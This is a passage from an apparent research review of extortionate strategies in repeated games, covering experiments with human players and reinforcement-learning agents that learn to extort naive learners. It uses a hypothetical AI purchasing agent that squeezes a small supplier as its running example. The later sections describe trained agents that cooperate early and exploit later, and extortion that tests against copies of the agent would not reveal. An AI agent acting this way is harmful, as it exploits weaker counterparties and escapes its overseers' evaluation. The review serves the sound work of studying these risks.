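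If both players adapt at the same speed and care only about their own scores, usually neither extorts the other. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) simulated pairs of such learners in a donation game where cooperating cost 1 and gave the other player 2. Only about 6% of pairs reached mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. When one learner instead tried to raise the pair's total score while the scores were close, and to narrow the gap when they were not, most pairs cooperated, even though the other learner was still selfish. The fair-minded learner cooperated occasionally and made further cooperation depend on the other's response, until cooperating became the selfish learner's best reply. An extortioner also makes its cooperation depend on the other player's response, but does so to get a larger share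 of the payoff.

These results come from models of evolving organisms and simple learners, so applying them to AI agents requires inference. Suppose the purchasing agent runs on a model whose weights its developer has frozen. The packaging supplier learns from each month's income but cannot retrain the agent. If the agent behaves extortionately and continues to when the supplier resists, it is in the position of the slow host, and learning quickly will only make the supplier give in sooner.

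Frozen weights do not guarantee this outcome. The agent may still adapt in context. If it settles disputes after three late shipments, for example, it has in effect adapted to the supplier. The weights might also encode a weak strategy, and a fixed strategy helps the agent only if it makes cooperation the other side's best reply. If the agent always pays in full, suppliers who experiment will find that they can ship late without penalty, and the agent can't learn to stop paying.

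Frequent updates could make the agent more or less demanding. If each update rewards what the agent earned in the last few weeks, the agent may start disputing every invoice once suppliers have become reliable, and the relationship would then collapse into mutual defection. If updates reward earnings over a longer period, resistance from suppliers could teach the agent to demand less. However, even monthly updates may be slow compared with a supplier who reconsiders every week, and one supplier's refusal will barely affect an update that pools results from thousands of suppliers. That supplier would bear the whole loss from refusing but share any improvement with all the others.

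### An ultimatum with two possible authors

Whether to resist extortion depends on whether the extortioner can respond. Press and Dyson distinguish opponents who merely adjust to their own scores from opponents with a *theory of mind*, meaning the ability to see that the extortioner has a strategy and might change it. Against the first kind, they advise the extortioner to keep her strategy fixed and stop watching the game. Against the second, the game is the ultimatum game described earlier, so she should watch for a refusal. If she sees one, she may lower χ, perhaps to 1.

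This gives her a reason to appear absent even when she is not, since a victim who believes she is away has no reason to hold out. An unsupervised software agent comes close to actually being absent. A supplier might understand exactly what the agent is doing and still find no one at the firm who would notice a refusal.

Press suggested in the online discussion that if both players understand zero-determinant strategies, they could make an enforceable treaty. Each can set the other's score, so each agrees to set it at 3 and to lower it for a while if the other breaks the agreement. Neither can gain by cheating, because neither controls their own score.

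The opponent can also issue an ultimatum of his own. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for fixed strategies against which an extortioner earns less the more she demands. They call these strategies *unbending*. They also required that her score not depend on φ, so that she can't escape the penalty by reacting more slowly.

Generous strategies are one example. Suppose Y uses the generous strategy with a factor of three, so that his shortfall below 3 points is three times X's. X plays an extortionate strategy, so that her gain above 1 is χ times his. Writing x and y for their averages,

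3 − y = 3(3 − x) and x − 1 = χ(y − 1)

Both relations must hold, and solving them gives

x = (7χ − 1)/(3χ − 1) and y = (3χ + 3)/(3χ − 1)

| χ | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 1.14 |

X scores highest at χ = 1, where the split is equal. If she only wants to raise her own score, she will keep lowering χ until it reaches 1. At every χ above 1, both players score less than they would under mutual cooperation, and Y loses three times as much as X.

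### Who should yield?

The next table combines this result with the earlier ones. X either plays fair, using tit-for-tat, or extorts with χ = 3. Y either always cooperates or uses the generous strategy. X's score comes first.

| | Y always cooperates | Y plays the generous strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **X plays fair** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **X extorts** | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.50, 1.50 |

If X is certain to extort, Y should give in, because Y then earns 1.91 instead of 1.50. If Y is certain to stay with the generous strategy, X should play fair, because X then earns 3 instead of 2.50. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so the payoffs alone can't determine who should yield. The advantage goes to whichever player the other believes won't change strategy. *Outlearning Extortioners by Fair-minded Unbending Strategies* (Chen and Fu, 2022, preprint) describes this as an ultimatum game with the roles reversed,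 in which the extortioner has to choose between a fair split and a demand that hurts both players.

Y usually doesn't know whether X can change, but he can find out without losing much. Compared with giving in, the generous strategy loses him 0.41 points a round, but he gains 1.09 points in every later round if X responds by playing fair. Suppose Y resists for the first tenth of a long relationship, then gives in if X hasn't changed. Resisting is worthwhile if the chance that X will change is greater than about 4%. If Y resisted by always defecting, he would lose 0.91 points a round, so the chance would have to be above 9%. Always defecting would also put more pressure on X, whose average would fall to 1 instead of 2.50.

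On these numbers, a victim should nearly always test an extortioner before giving in. But an extortioner who expects a test has a reason to wait until it ends, and a family business short of cash may be unable to resist for as long as a large firm can wait. The calculation also assumes that Y cares only about his own points, which is not true of many people. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) found in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* that participants refused to cooperate fully with extortioners even when refusing lowered their own payoffs.

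### Other unbending strategies

Every zero-determinant strategy with χ above 1 and a baseline higher than the mutual-defection payoff is unbending. So are some strategies outside that family, including the PSO Gambler, which came from a computer search for high-scoring play. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after exploiting the other player. It cooperates about 52% of the time after being exploited and 12% after mutual defection. When an extortioner with χ = 3 plays the Gambler, she averages 1.91 and the Gambler averages 1.30. She would get more from the generous strategy.

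An unbending strategy can fail to lead a learner to cooperation. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) studies a learner in the donation game who can choose any response to the other player's last move. If cooperation's benefit is at least about 1.62 times its cost, always returning cooperation earns this learner the most against any strategy in the Gambler's class. But against some of these strategies, a learner who starts out mostly defecting and improves in small steps gets stuck at constant defection.

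Chen and Fu also let both players learn, and varied the speed of learning. Unbending players could adapt quickly and still bring about fair cooperation, as long as they stayed somewhat unbending. An opponent therefore doesn't have to be as rigid as the extortioner to resist extortion.

Win-stay lose-shift is not unbending with the conventional payoffs, because an extortioner gains by demanding more from it. She averages 2.25 points against it at χ = 2, 2.36 at χ = 3 and 2.56 at χ = 10. Chen and Fu found that an extortioner loses by demanding more, and that win-stay lose-shift outscores every extortioner, when T + S is less than 2P, meaning that the pair earns less in total when only one player cooperates than when both defect.

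An extortioner and a win-stay lose-shift player never settle into mutual cooperation. After both defect, win-stay lose-shift tries cooperating, and the extortioner exploits it by defecting again. It then goes back to defecting. If she cooperates in that round, it exploits her and defects again. When T + S is less than 2P, her rule gets her exploited more often than she exploits her opponent. With payoffs of T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3, an extortioner with χ = 3 averages −0.52 and win-stay lose-shift averages −0.17. At χ = 10, the scores are −0.64 and −0.06. Her rule still makes her score a multiple of her opponent's, so when both scores are negative, she loses more.

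Win-stay lose-shift beats the extortioner but still scores below the 0 that both players would have earned by always defecting. A naive learner who starts by always defecting would avoid this loss. In these games, his first attempt at cooperation lowers his score, so he would keep defecting.

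## Experiments with human players

In the theory, an extortioner's victim gives in because doing so earns more. To test whether people behave this way, researchers have had volunteers play for money against computer programs that use an extortionate strategy. Because the program's strategy is fixed, the researchers know how much money each refusal to give in costs the volunteer, which is harder to know with a human opponent. In other experiments, people have played against each other, and researchers have looked for extortion in the results.

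### Sixty rounds against an unknown opponent

In late 2013, Hilbe and colleagues invited 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg to play 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each round paid 50, 30, 10 or 0 cents, or ten cents per point of the conventional payoffs. The researchers did not tell the students how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they had. Six students took part in each session, so they could easily have assumed they were playing each other.

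Each student played against one of four programs. One extorted with χ = 3, using the probabilities 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0 from earlier, and another extorted with χ = 1.5. The other two used generous strategies with factors of 3 and 1.5. Against all four, a student would earn the most by cooperating in every round.

| Program | Rounds in which students cooperated | Program's average score | Its score if students had always cooperated |
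|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, χ = 3 | 29.6% | 1.92 | 3.73 |
| Extortion, χ = 1.5 | 39.5% | 2.08 | 3.31 |
| Generosity, factor 1.5 | 64.8% | 2.35 | 3 |
| Generosity, factor 3 | 70.3% | 2.37 | 3 |

The separate cooperation rates come from a later reanalysis by McAvoy and colleagues.

The extortionate programs outscored the students they played, as expected from the mathematics, but the generous programs earned about 18% more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortionate programs and 67.7% with generous ones. Excluding the €10 attendance fee, students averaged about 1.28 points a round against the extortionate program with χ = 3 and 2.80 against the more generous program.

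The gap widened during the game. Cooperation with generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Cooperation with extortioners rose only from 30% to 40%, which could be due to chance. A third of the students facing an extortioner did not cooperate at all in the last ten rounds, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

### Refusal as costly punishment

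Withholding cooperation from an extortioner lowers both players' scores. Hilbe and colleagues estimated that when a student's cooperation rate with the χ = 3 program was ten percentage points lower, the student earned 1.1 cents less per round and the program earned 2.9 cents less. Economists use the term *costly punishment* for giving up income to reduce someone else's. The program's loss was about 2.6 times the student's, which is close to the ratios in experiments that give players an explicit option to punish.

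In an endless game, the extortioner would lose exactly χ points for each point the victim gives up, so a victim can inflict the same loss on a greedier extortioner by giving up fewer points. At χ = 10, giving up one point takes ten from the extortioner.

The students punished heavily. Compared with cooperating in every round, the average student facing the χ = 3 program gave up about 0.63 points a round, or nearly €4 over the whole game, and reduced the program's score by about 1.8 points a round. Since the program couldn't respond, the students gained nothing by punishing it.

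It is less clear whether the students meant to punish anyone. More than half said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions, but they may also have been following a simple habit. They cooperated 81.1% of the time after their opponent cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it defected. A player who followed those two percentages would cooperate in about 33% of rounds with the χ = 3 extortioner and 65% with the corresponding generous program, which is close to what the students did. Some match is expected, because the percentages come from the same students. Still, it suggests that people can punish an extortioner without noticing the extortion.

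The students may also have needed more time to learn that cooperating earned them more. Hilbe and colleagues doubt this, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar financial incentives. But the generous programs were easier to learn from, because they always cooperated after a student had cooperated, whereas the χ = 3 extortioner did so only 54% or 69% of the time, depending on its own last move.

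McAvoy and colleagues used the data to compare the selfish and fair-minded learners described earlier. A selfish learner should learn to cooperate with both of the stronger programs, because the financial incentive is the same. A fair-minded learner should cooperate fully only with the generous program, because full cooperation with the extortioner produces the most unequal scores. Simulated learners behaved as expected, and the students more closely resembled the fair-minded learner. The students cooperated in 31.3% of the first three rounds with either program. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program and 33.3% with the extortioner. The difference was smaller with the milder programs, where cooperating leads to less inequality.

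This is evidence that the students weren't selfish learners who accurately judge which strategy earns more, but they could still have been selfish and slow to learn. The simulated learners could reliably tell which of two strategies would earn more, while the students had to work that out from 60 rounds of partly random play. Only 16 students faced each of the stronger programs.

### Five hundred rounds against a known computer

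Zhijian Wang and colleagues, in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested two of these explanations by varying how long people played and what they knew about their opponent. They recruited 256 students at Zhejiang University, 32 for each of eight versions of the experiment. Each student played the χ = 3 extortioner or the generous program with a factor of three for either 60 or 500 rounds, after which the game had a 10% chance of ending in each round, so nobody could plan for the last one. The researchers told half of the students that they would play a fixed computer program and the other half only that they would play a fixed opponent. All had pen and paper to track the results.

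| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer not disclosed** | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more |
| **Computer disclosed** | No significant difference | Extortion earned more (2.943 to 2.263) |

Making the games longer did not by itself change which strategy won. In 500-round games where people were not told that they faced a computer, their cooperation with the extortioner fell as the game went on. When they were told, it rose from 56.3% in the first 100 rounds to 75.7% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.127 points, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

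*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), a preprint on the long games with disclosure, suggests why people took so long to give in. Defecting earns more in the next round, whatever happened in the last one. After mutual cooperation, for example, a person facing the extortioner can expect 3.77 points from defecting and 2.08 from cooperating. The benefit of cooperating comes a round later. Someone who has just cooperated can expect at least 1.61 points in the next round, while someone who has just defected can expect at most 1. To see this benefit, a player has to compare rounds that follow cooperation with rounds that follow defection, as well as the two moves within a round.

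Disclosure seems to have made people less likely to answer defection with defection. In the long games with disclosure, people cooperated 60.8% of the time when the extortioner had just defected. In the German experiment, the figure across all four programs was 22.0%. Wang and colleagues think that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person, and cite earlier bargaining experiments that found this.

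Their disclosure, though, told people both that the opponent was not human and that its program was fixed, so punishing it could not change its strategy. The researchers ask whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy the same way. The distinction matters for software agents, which are not human but may well adapt. If people gave in mainly because resistance was useless, they might resist an agent they expected to adapt.

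In this experiment, people who knew that they faced a computer still cooperated significantly more with the generous program in the 60-round games. The difference disappeared only in the 500-round games, although McAvoy and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that it disappears when people know that they face a computer.

### Why generosity earned so little

In the long games with disclosure, the extortioner won without getting much more cooperation than the generous program. People cooperated with the extortioner in 68.4% of rounds and with the generous program in 64.5%, a difference that could be chance. Xu and colleagues report a much larger difference in how often the programs themselves cooperated, 43.6% of rounds for the extortioner and 74.1% for the generous program. These rates and the average scores can be used to calculate how often each outcome occurred.

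| Outcome | Extortionate program | Generous program |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 36% | 58% |
| Only the person cooperated | 33% | 7% |
| Only the program cooperated | 8% | 17% |
| Both defected | 24% | 19% |

The extortioner scored 5 points in a third of all rounds. The generous program did so in only 7% and scored nothing in 17%. People playing against the generous program still defected in about one round in three, and its rule makes it bear three quarters of the loss when cooperation is incomplete. These people averaged 2.75 points, only 0.25 below the 3 points for mutual cooperation, while the program averaged 0.74 below. People who faced the extortioner averaged 1.70.

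The result shows that extortion can beat a very forgiving program, but that is a fairly low standard. Nobody tested a firmer but fair program, such as tit-for-tat, under the same conditions. Over all 500 rounds, the extortioner averaged 2.943 points, slightly below the 3 that steady mutual cooperation would have earned. A company seeking to maximise its income could not conclude from this experiment that its agent should extort.

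It also matters who gets the money. In the main text of their article, Wang and colleagues report that participants received cash for their own points, but don't mention anyone receiving cash for the program's. If people believed that the program's points were worth nothing to anyone, giving in meant scoring lower than a machine without making anyone else richer. A supplier who gives in to an AI purchasing agent, however, transfers money to the firm that owns it, and might resent that as much as being exploited by a person. Later experiments with AI partners address this more directly. Wang and colleagues did suggest that firms might build extortionate strategies into AI products to increase their profits.

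### A prisoner's dilemma reconstructed from offers

Pulcu (2024), in *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness*, concluded that people cannot escape extortion by self-interested opponents. The data came from 50 people who had played an ultimatum game against two programs, one self-interested and one fairer. In each of 120 trials, the participant chose one of two ways to divide some money, and the program accepted or rejected the offer.

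To turn this into a prisoner's dilemma, Pulcu counted a participant as cooperating when they chose the offer that the program seemed more likely to accept, and counted the program as cooperating when it accepted. He used average rewards as the payoffs and calculated how each pair would score if their observed behaviour continued indefinitely. The self-interested program outscored the participant in 70% of cases and the fair-minded program did so in 14%.

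This is weak evidence about extortion, because nobody in the study played a prisoner's dilemma. The programs responded to the current offer, but the analysis describes them as strategies that react to the previous round. The reconstructed payoffs did not always satisfy the conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, and they counted the money in a rejected offer as a loss. The differences in average projected score between people and programs were not statistically significant. Pulcu also checked all 100 pairings for a true zero-determinant strategy and found none, so "extortion" here mostly means that one side got more than the other.

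### When people extort each other

Experiments in which people play against programs can show how people respond to extortion, but not whether they would choose it themselves. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), pairs of students played 49 rounds against each other. In one version, the players earned only what they made in the game. In another, one randomly chosen player would get an extra €10 for finishing at least 10% ahead of the partner. In a third, either player could win this bonus.

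The researchers looked for players whose partners could earn more only by cooperating more, and who gained more from that cooperation than their partners did. They found eight such players in the version with a chosen player and eleven in the version where either player could win the bonus. Without a bonus, they found no sign of extortion, and nine players behaved generously. The bonus also made the pairs less productive, as players cooperated in 35% of rounds with it and 55% without it.

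The partners often defected in protest, but the extortioners did not give way. In the version with a chosen player, all but one of the extortioners became less cooperative as the game went on. Without the €10 bonus for finishing ahead, they would have earned significantly less than the generous players. The bonus meant they could afford to lose money in the game. A firm would create the same incentive if it rewarded its purchasing agent for doing better than its suppliers instead of for the money it made.

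Players were also less willing to play again with partners who extorted them. The researchers asked players how much they would like to play with the same partner again, on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players received an average rating of 2.0 from their partners, while chosen players who extorted received 5.1. These ratings had no consequences in the experiment because players could not choose their partners.

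### The power to replace a partner

Protest is riskier when the extortioner can replace the person who protests. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) tested the effect of this power. In each group, a central player played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two partners for 60 rounds. In 29 groups, the central player could swap one partner every ten rounds for a fourth person, who earned nothing while waiting. The other 17 groups had no fourth person, so partners could not be replaced.

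The researchers classified a central player as an extortioner if the player cooperated at least 10% less than the partners did and the partner who cooperated less earned less than the one who cooperated more. Only one of the 17 central players who couldn't replace anyone met both conditions, compared with 13 of the 29 who could.

The power to replace partners worked largely because central players used it on people who resisted. Partners who had cooperated in at most half of the rounds had a 51% chance of being replaced, compared with 17% for more cooperative partners. The extortioners returned cooperation only 43% of the time, yet their partners still cooperated in 59% of rounds. In questionnaires, many of the replaced partners said they regretted resisting early on.

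Extortioners averaged 2.71 points per interaction, compared with 2.21 for the central players who did not extort. The extortioners' partners averaged 1.61, compared with 2.21 for the other central players' partners. These differences probably overstate the effect of extortion. Extortioners were defined partly by cooperating less than their partners, which automatically gives them a higher score than their partners. Central players who had compliant partners by chance would also have been more likely to meet the definition.

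Comparing all groups with and without replacement avoids this problem. The power to replace partners raised the central players' average from 2.07 to 2.43 points, while their partners' average barely changed, from 1.88 to 1.94. Fear of replacement increased cooperation, and the central players received nearly all of the benefit. However, 16 of the 29 central players did not use this power to extort, so the average combines groups that behaved differently.

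This experiment is the closest to the packaging business. A large firm can usually find another supplier more easily than a small supplier can find another large customer. If the firm's purchasing agent can also choose suppliers, shipping late in protest may lose the family the contract before it changes the agent's behaviour.

### How a public record can help an extortioner

*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) reports an experiment with 112 students in Trento, which suggests that a public record of past behaviour can expose people to extortion rather than protect them from it. In the game, a truster decides whether to rely on a trustee, who decides at the same time whether to honour that trust. Each earns 4 points if both cooperate. The truster does best by cooperating as long as the trustee cooperates more than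 a quarter of the time, so a trustee can cheat fairly often and still be worth trusting.

The players kept the same role throughout but met a new partner in every round. In some groups, the truster saw only what the trustee had done in the previous round. In others, the truster saw how often the trustee had cooperated in all earlier rounds. The researchers counted trustees who averaged more than 4 points as successful extortioners. This definition is broader than the mathematical one because it does not require a fixed ratio between the players' gains.

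When trusters could see the long-run rate, 10 of the 29 trustees succeeded. In a second part of the experiment, a computer played strategies that the students had written down in advance, and 17 of the 29 succeeded. When trusters could see only the last move, none of the 27 trustees succeeded in either part, although many tried.

A long-run record lets a trustee show that they cheat only some of the time. Trusters who saw only the last move couldn't distinguish a trustee who cooperates 75% of the time from one who has started to cheat constantly, so most of them punished defections, which made cheating unprofitable. With the full record, a truster can tolerate some cheating and withdraw trust only if the trustee's cooperation rate falls below a minimum. No truster insisted on full cooperation. The most common minimum was 50%, and around a fifth of the trusters accepted 25%, at which trusting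 earns them no more than refusing.

The researchers compare the game to an ultimatum game in which the trustee's cooperation rate is the offer. Their trusters accepted much worse offers than people usually do when someone proposes an unequal split of money. Suppliers might likewise learn from an agent's published record of disputed invoices how much they have to put up with, especially if every alternative looks similar.

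### Choosing someone to extort on your behalf

A company that uses an AI agent to bargain is relying on a representative. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) studied human representatives in a game modelled on climate negotiations. In the basic version, six players start with €40 each and have ten rounds to put a combined €120 into a common fund. If they succeed, they keep whatever they have left. If they fail, they have a 90% chance of losing it all. A fair share is €20 each, but every player would like to pay less and have the others make up the difference.

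In another version, 18 people formed six "countries" of three, and a representative of each country decided how much to contribute from the three members' money. The researchers picked the first representatives at random. Even so, these representatives contributed less than people playing for themselves. In the first game, 33% of their groups reached the target, compared with 60% of the groups of six individuals.

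The countries then held elections, and the representatives who won re-election after the first game had contributed less than those who lost. People voted mostly for candidates whose election pledges were like their own, whether fair or selfish. But selfish players were more common among the representatives than in the groups where people played for themselves.

Fair players fully made up for the selfish players' shortfall in 73 of 135 games (54%) across all versions. Over the three games, fair players increased their contributions, while selfish players did not increase theirs significantly. Milinski and colleagues call the selfish players extortioners because they consistently paid less and made it worthwhile for others to pay more. The selfish players did not follow a zero-determinant rule from the prisoner's dilemma, and in the version with 18 individual players, the others did not reliably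 compensate for them.

The researchers suggest that people tolerated this because they had so much to lose by refusing. A student who refused the χ = 3 program in the prisoner's dilemma still earned 1 point a round instead of 1.91, whereas a fair player who refused to cover the shortfall would probably lose everything.

In the review *Extortion*, Milinski (2021) estimated from the experiments on bonuses, replacement and representatives that about 40% of people might be potential extortioners. That figure describes how often students extorted when the situation favoured it. In the replacement experiment, 45% of central players who could replace their partners extorted, compared with 6% of those who could not, so the rate depended heavily on the rules. Milinski also calls extortion prosocial because it is mostly cooperative, but the extortionate central players cooperated in only 37% of rounds,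 and the χ = 3 program in the long games with disclosure cooperated in 44%.

### What refusing costs and what it can achieve

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can suggest explanations but not prove them.

| Study | Opponent | Length | Balance of power | Who could change partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbe and colleagues, 2014 | Program, not disclosed | 60 rounds | Equal options | Nobody |
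| Wang and colleagues | Program, disclosed to half | 60 or 500 rounds | Equal options | Nobody |
| Becks and Milinski | Person | 49 rounds | Equal options, sometimes a bonus for one player | Nobody |
| Hilbe and colleagues, 2016 | People | 60 rounds | One central player | The central player, in 29 groups |
| D’Arcangelo and colleagues | New person each round | At least 20 rounds | Only trustees could extort | Nobody, as matching was random |
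| Milinski and colleagues | Groups of people | Three games of 10 rounds | Equal options, but failure could cost everything | Voters could replace representatives |

The length of the game mattered most when people had to learn by trial and error that giving in would benefit them. Against a program with random elements, even 60 rounds with disclosure were not enough for extortion to beat generosity. People who could lose their place learned faster and gave in within a 60-round game, probably because they could see what happened to those who resisted.

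Power and disclosure both seem to change what people can expect from refusing. A player who refuses an unknown opponent loses little at first and might get better terms later. Refusing an opponent known to be a fixed program achieves nothing, and players who refuse someone who can replace them may lose all their income. People gave in more often in the last two cases, which fits a mixture of self-interest and fairness better than either motive alone. Purely selfish players would have tried harder to find the best reply in every version, and players who cared only about equality would have refused the known computer too.

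On this reading, suppliers facing an unsupervised purchasing agent would be in an even weaker position if the firm could easily replace them. This inference comes from games that students played for small sums, and none of the games involved an AI agent acting for a company.

None of the experiments let the weaker player leave for a better partner. Wang and colleagues concluded that people facing such a strategy cannot avoid extortion unless they can leave the game. The ratings in Becks and Milinski's study suggest that many people would leave if they could.

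## Reinforcement learning agents that learn to extort

The programs in the human experiments extorted people because researchers had given them the probabilities to follow. A company is more likely to reward an agent for results and let it learn a strategy through training. In simulations, this kind of training has produced extortion when the agent was rewarded over a period long enough for the other player to learn from how the agent treated it.

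### Why two ordinary learners defect

The main studies of learned extortion use the donation game from earlier, in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2. Each player therefore gains 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 point and the defector gains 2.

Suppose two naive learners start by tossing a coin in every round to decide whether to cooperate. A player loses a point by cooperating, and doing so doesn't change what the other player does, so both learners cooperate less and less until they always defect. If one of them then tries cooperating once, it loses a point and gets nothing in return.

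Either learner could have prevented this by reciprocating cooperation, which would have taught the other that cooperating is rewarded. But a naive learner ignores its effect on what the other learns.

### Learning to shape an opponent

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues published an algorithm that does include this effect, called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Write θ1 and θ2 for the numbers that determine the two players' strategies, and V1(θ1, θ2) for player 1's expected reward. A naive learner changes θ1 in the direction that raises V1 while θ2 stays the same. LOLA instead raises

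V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2)

where Δθ2 is the step that player 2 is about to take to increase its own reward. That step depends partly on how player 1 plays, so LOLA can choose θ1 for its influence on the step. Two LOLA agents can learn to cooperate with each other.

LOLA needs to know the opponent's parameters, θ2, which a real opponent would not reveal, and it has to assume how the opponent learns. Model-free opponent shaping, which Christopher Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead treats a whole series of games, with the opponent learning in between, as one long game. The opponent's learning becomes part of the environment, so the agent can discover how to influence it by trial and error. Researchers have since tried opponent shaping with language models.

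### How training arrives at extortion

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues studied what such an agent learns when its opponents are naive. Both players used memory-one strategies, so the researchers could calculate expected rewards exactly. The naive learner took a series of steps, each raising its own reward. The other agent's reward was the total it earned over the series.

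The next table shows why this makes extortion attractive. It gives the agent's average payoff per round against a naive learner that starts by tossing a coin.

| Agent's strategy | At the start | After the learner has adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.00 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Extortion, χ = 3 | 0.64 | 1.29 |

An agent that looked only at the first game would always defect. Over a long enough series, extortion earns the most of the three. A higher χ is not necessarily better, because the learner would have less to gain from cooperating and would probably take longer to learn to cooperate.

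Meulemans and colleagues found that training led to extortion even when the agent started out always defecting. From that starting point, the agent benefits from raising only one of its four cooperation probabilities, the one that applies after it has defected against a cooperator. If a learner that normally defects cooperates once, it loses 1 point, then gains 2 points if the agent cooperates in the next round. The learner therefore gains on average if the agent cooperates more than half the time after exploiting it. The χ = 3 rule for this game cooperates five times in seven in that situation.

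The researchers also measured how close the trained strategies were to Press and Dyson's formula. For each of 64 training runs, they looked for the values of χ and φ that brought the formula closest to the four learned probabilities, then added up the squared differences. The formula fitted the trained strategies well but did not fit 64 randomly generated ones.

They did not expect an exact match. The formula is for an endless game in which every round counts equally, whereas their agents gave slightly less weight to later rounds. Training also rewarded everything the agent earned while the learner was still adapting, but the formula covers only long-run averages. A good fit doesn't by itself prove extortion, because the formula gives tit-for-tat when χ = 1. The evidence for extortion is that the agents earned more than the learners they had taught to cooperate.

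### Cooperation first, exploitation later

Exact calculation is possible only in very simple games, so the team also trained neural network agents from experience. Each agent's opponent was a naive learner that played 16 ten-round games in parallel, updated its strategy, and repeated this 20 times. The agent saw the history of earlier games but had no direct information about how its opponent learned.

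After training, there was little defection in the early games, but the agent exploited the learner towards the end of the series. This is closer to the behaviour of the manipulator in Christiano's essay, who rewards payment until it becomes a habit, than to a fixed threefold split. Someone who watched only the first few games would probably have thought the agent was cooperative.

Whether an agent learned to extort depended on how its training method weighted the current game against later ones. A single move has little effect on a learner that averages over 16 games, but that effect carries over into all 16 of the next games. The new method accounted for this, while model-free opponent shaping gave the current game too much weight. In the same experiment, agents trained with model-free opponent shaping defected from the start and earned less.

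Meulemans and colleagues also tried a game with more than two moves. Two players on a small grid earn points by picking apples, which grow faster when a nearby river is clean. Cleaning takes time away from picking, and either player can "zap" the other, freezing it for five steps. Agents trained against naive learners got them to do more of the cleaning and to zap less. This unequal division of work is evidence of exploitation, but it is a looser standard than a fixed ratio between payoffs.

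In the apple game, naive learners still earned more against the extortionate agents than against agents trained by other methods. A victim can also gain in the prisoner's dilemma, where giving in to the χ = 3 rule brings an average of 0.43 points a round, compared with zero for mutual defection. Learned extortion can therefore leave both players better off than ordinary learning would, although the extortioner gets most of the improvement.

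### Extorting an opponent that adapts during the game

Those naive learners changed their strategies only between games. People adapt during an interaction, and so do language models when they learn in context. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) tested whether training could also produce extortion of opponents that adapt during a game. Meulemans worked on both studies, so they are not independent.

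They first trained an agent in games of 100 rounds against memory-one strategies chosen at random. The agent had to work out which strategy it faced by watching the other player's moves. It learned to do this in context and to switch, within the same game, to whatever earned the most against that opponent.

The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. The frozen agent had done well against random strategies by finding the best reply, but the best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate.

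How much the extortioner earned depended on the training method. The team's own method uses a network that predicts how the game will continue and favours moves with a higher predicted reward. An extortioner trained this way earned about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than the 1 point it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation. An extortioner trained with actor-critic, a standard method, earned about 1.25. When one player averages 1.25 points a round, the other can average at most 0.5, so this extortioner earned at least two and a half times as much as its victim.

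The larger figure is less convincing as evidence of extortion, though. The actor-critic agent's play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues suspect it had found a complicated way to exploit that particular frozen network. The same strategy might not work against other opponents. The agent that earned 0.9 behaved more like a regular extortioner.

### When two extortioners train together

Two extortioners with fixed strategies end up in mutual defection, but the outcome can be different if both are still learning. Against an extortioner, the most profitable change a learner can make is to cooperate more, so both do, and their strategies gradually stop being extortionate. Both teams observed this. In the experiments of Weis and colleagues, cooperation increased both within a game and from one stage of training to the next. With the actor-critic method, however, some pairs later fell back into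 mutual defection.

The teams also varied whom the agents met in training.

| Study | Training partners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meulemans and colleagues | Naive learners | Extortion |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Other shaping agents | Mutual defection |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Both | Cooperation with shaping agents, extortion of naive learners |
| Weis and colleagues | Random fixed strategies and another learning agent | Cooperation between the learning agents |
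| Weis and colleagues | The same, with the opponent identified at the start | Mutual defection |
| Weis and colleagues | Another learning agent only | Mutual defection |

The last two rows are *ablations*, experiments that remove one ingredient to see whether it matters. An agent has no reason to learn how to adapt to its opponent during the game if it already knows the opponent's identity or only ever meets one other learner. Without this ability, the agents couldn't extort each other, and nothing led them to stop defecting. In these experiments, being vulnerable to extortion helped the agents learn to cooperate, which is why the researchers recommend training against varied partners.

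The third row is the most relevant to people. Those agents did not know who they were facing, but they cooperated with opponents that could shape them in return and extorted those that could not. A purchasing agent trained against a similar mix of opponents might deal fairly with other companies' agents but extort a small supplier. Testing it against copies of itself would not reveal the extortion.

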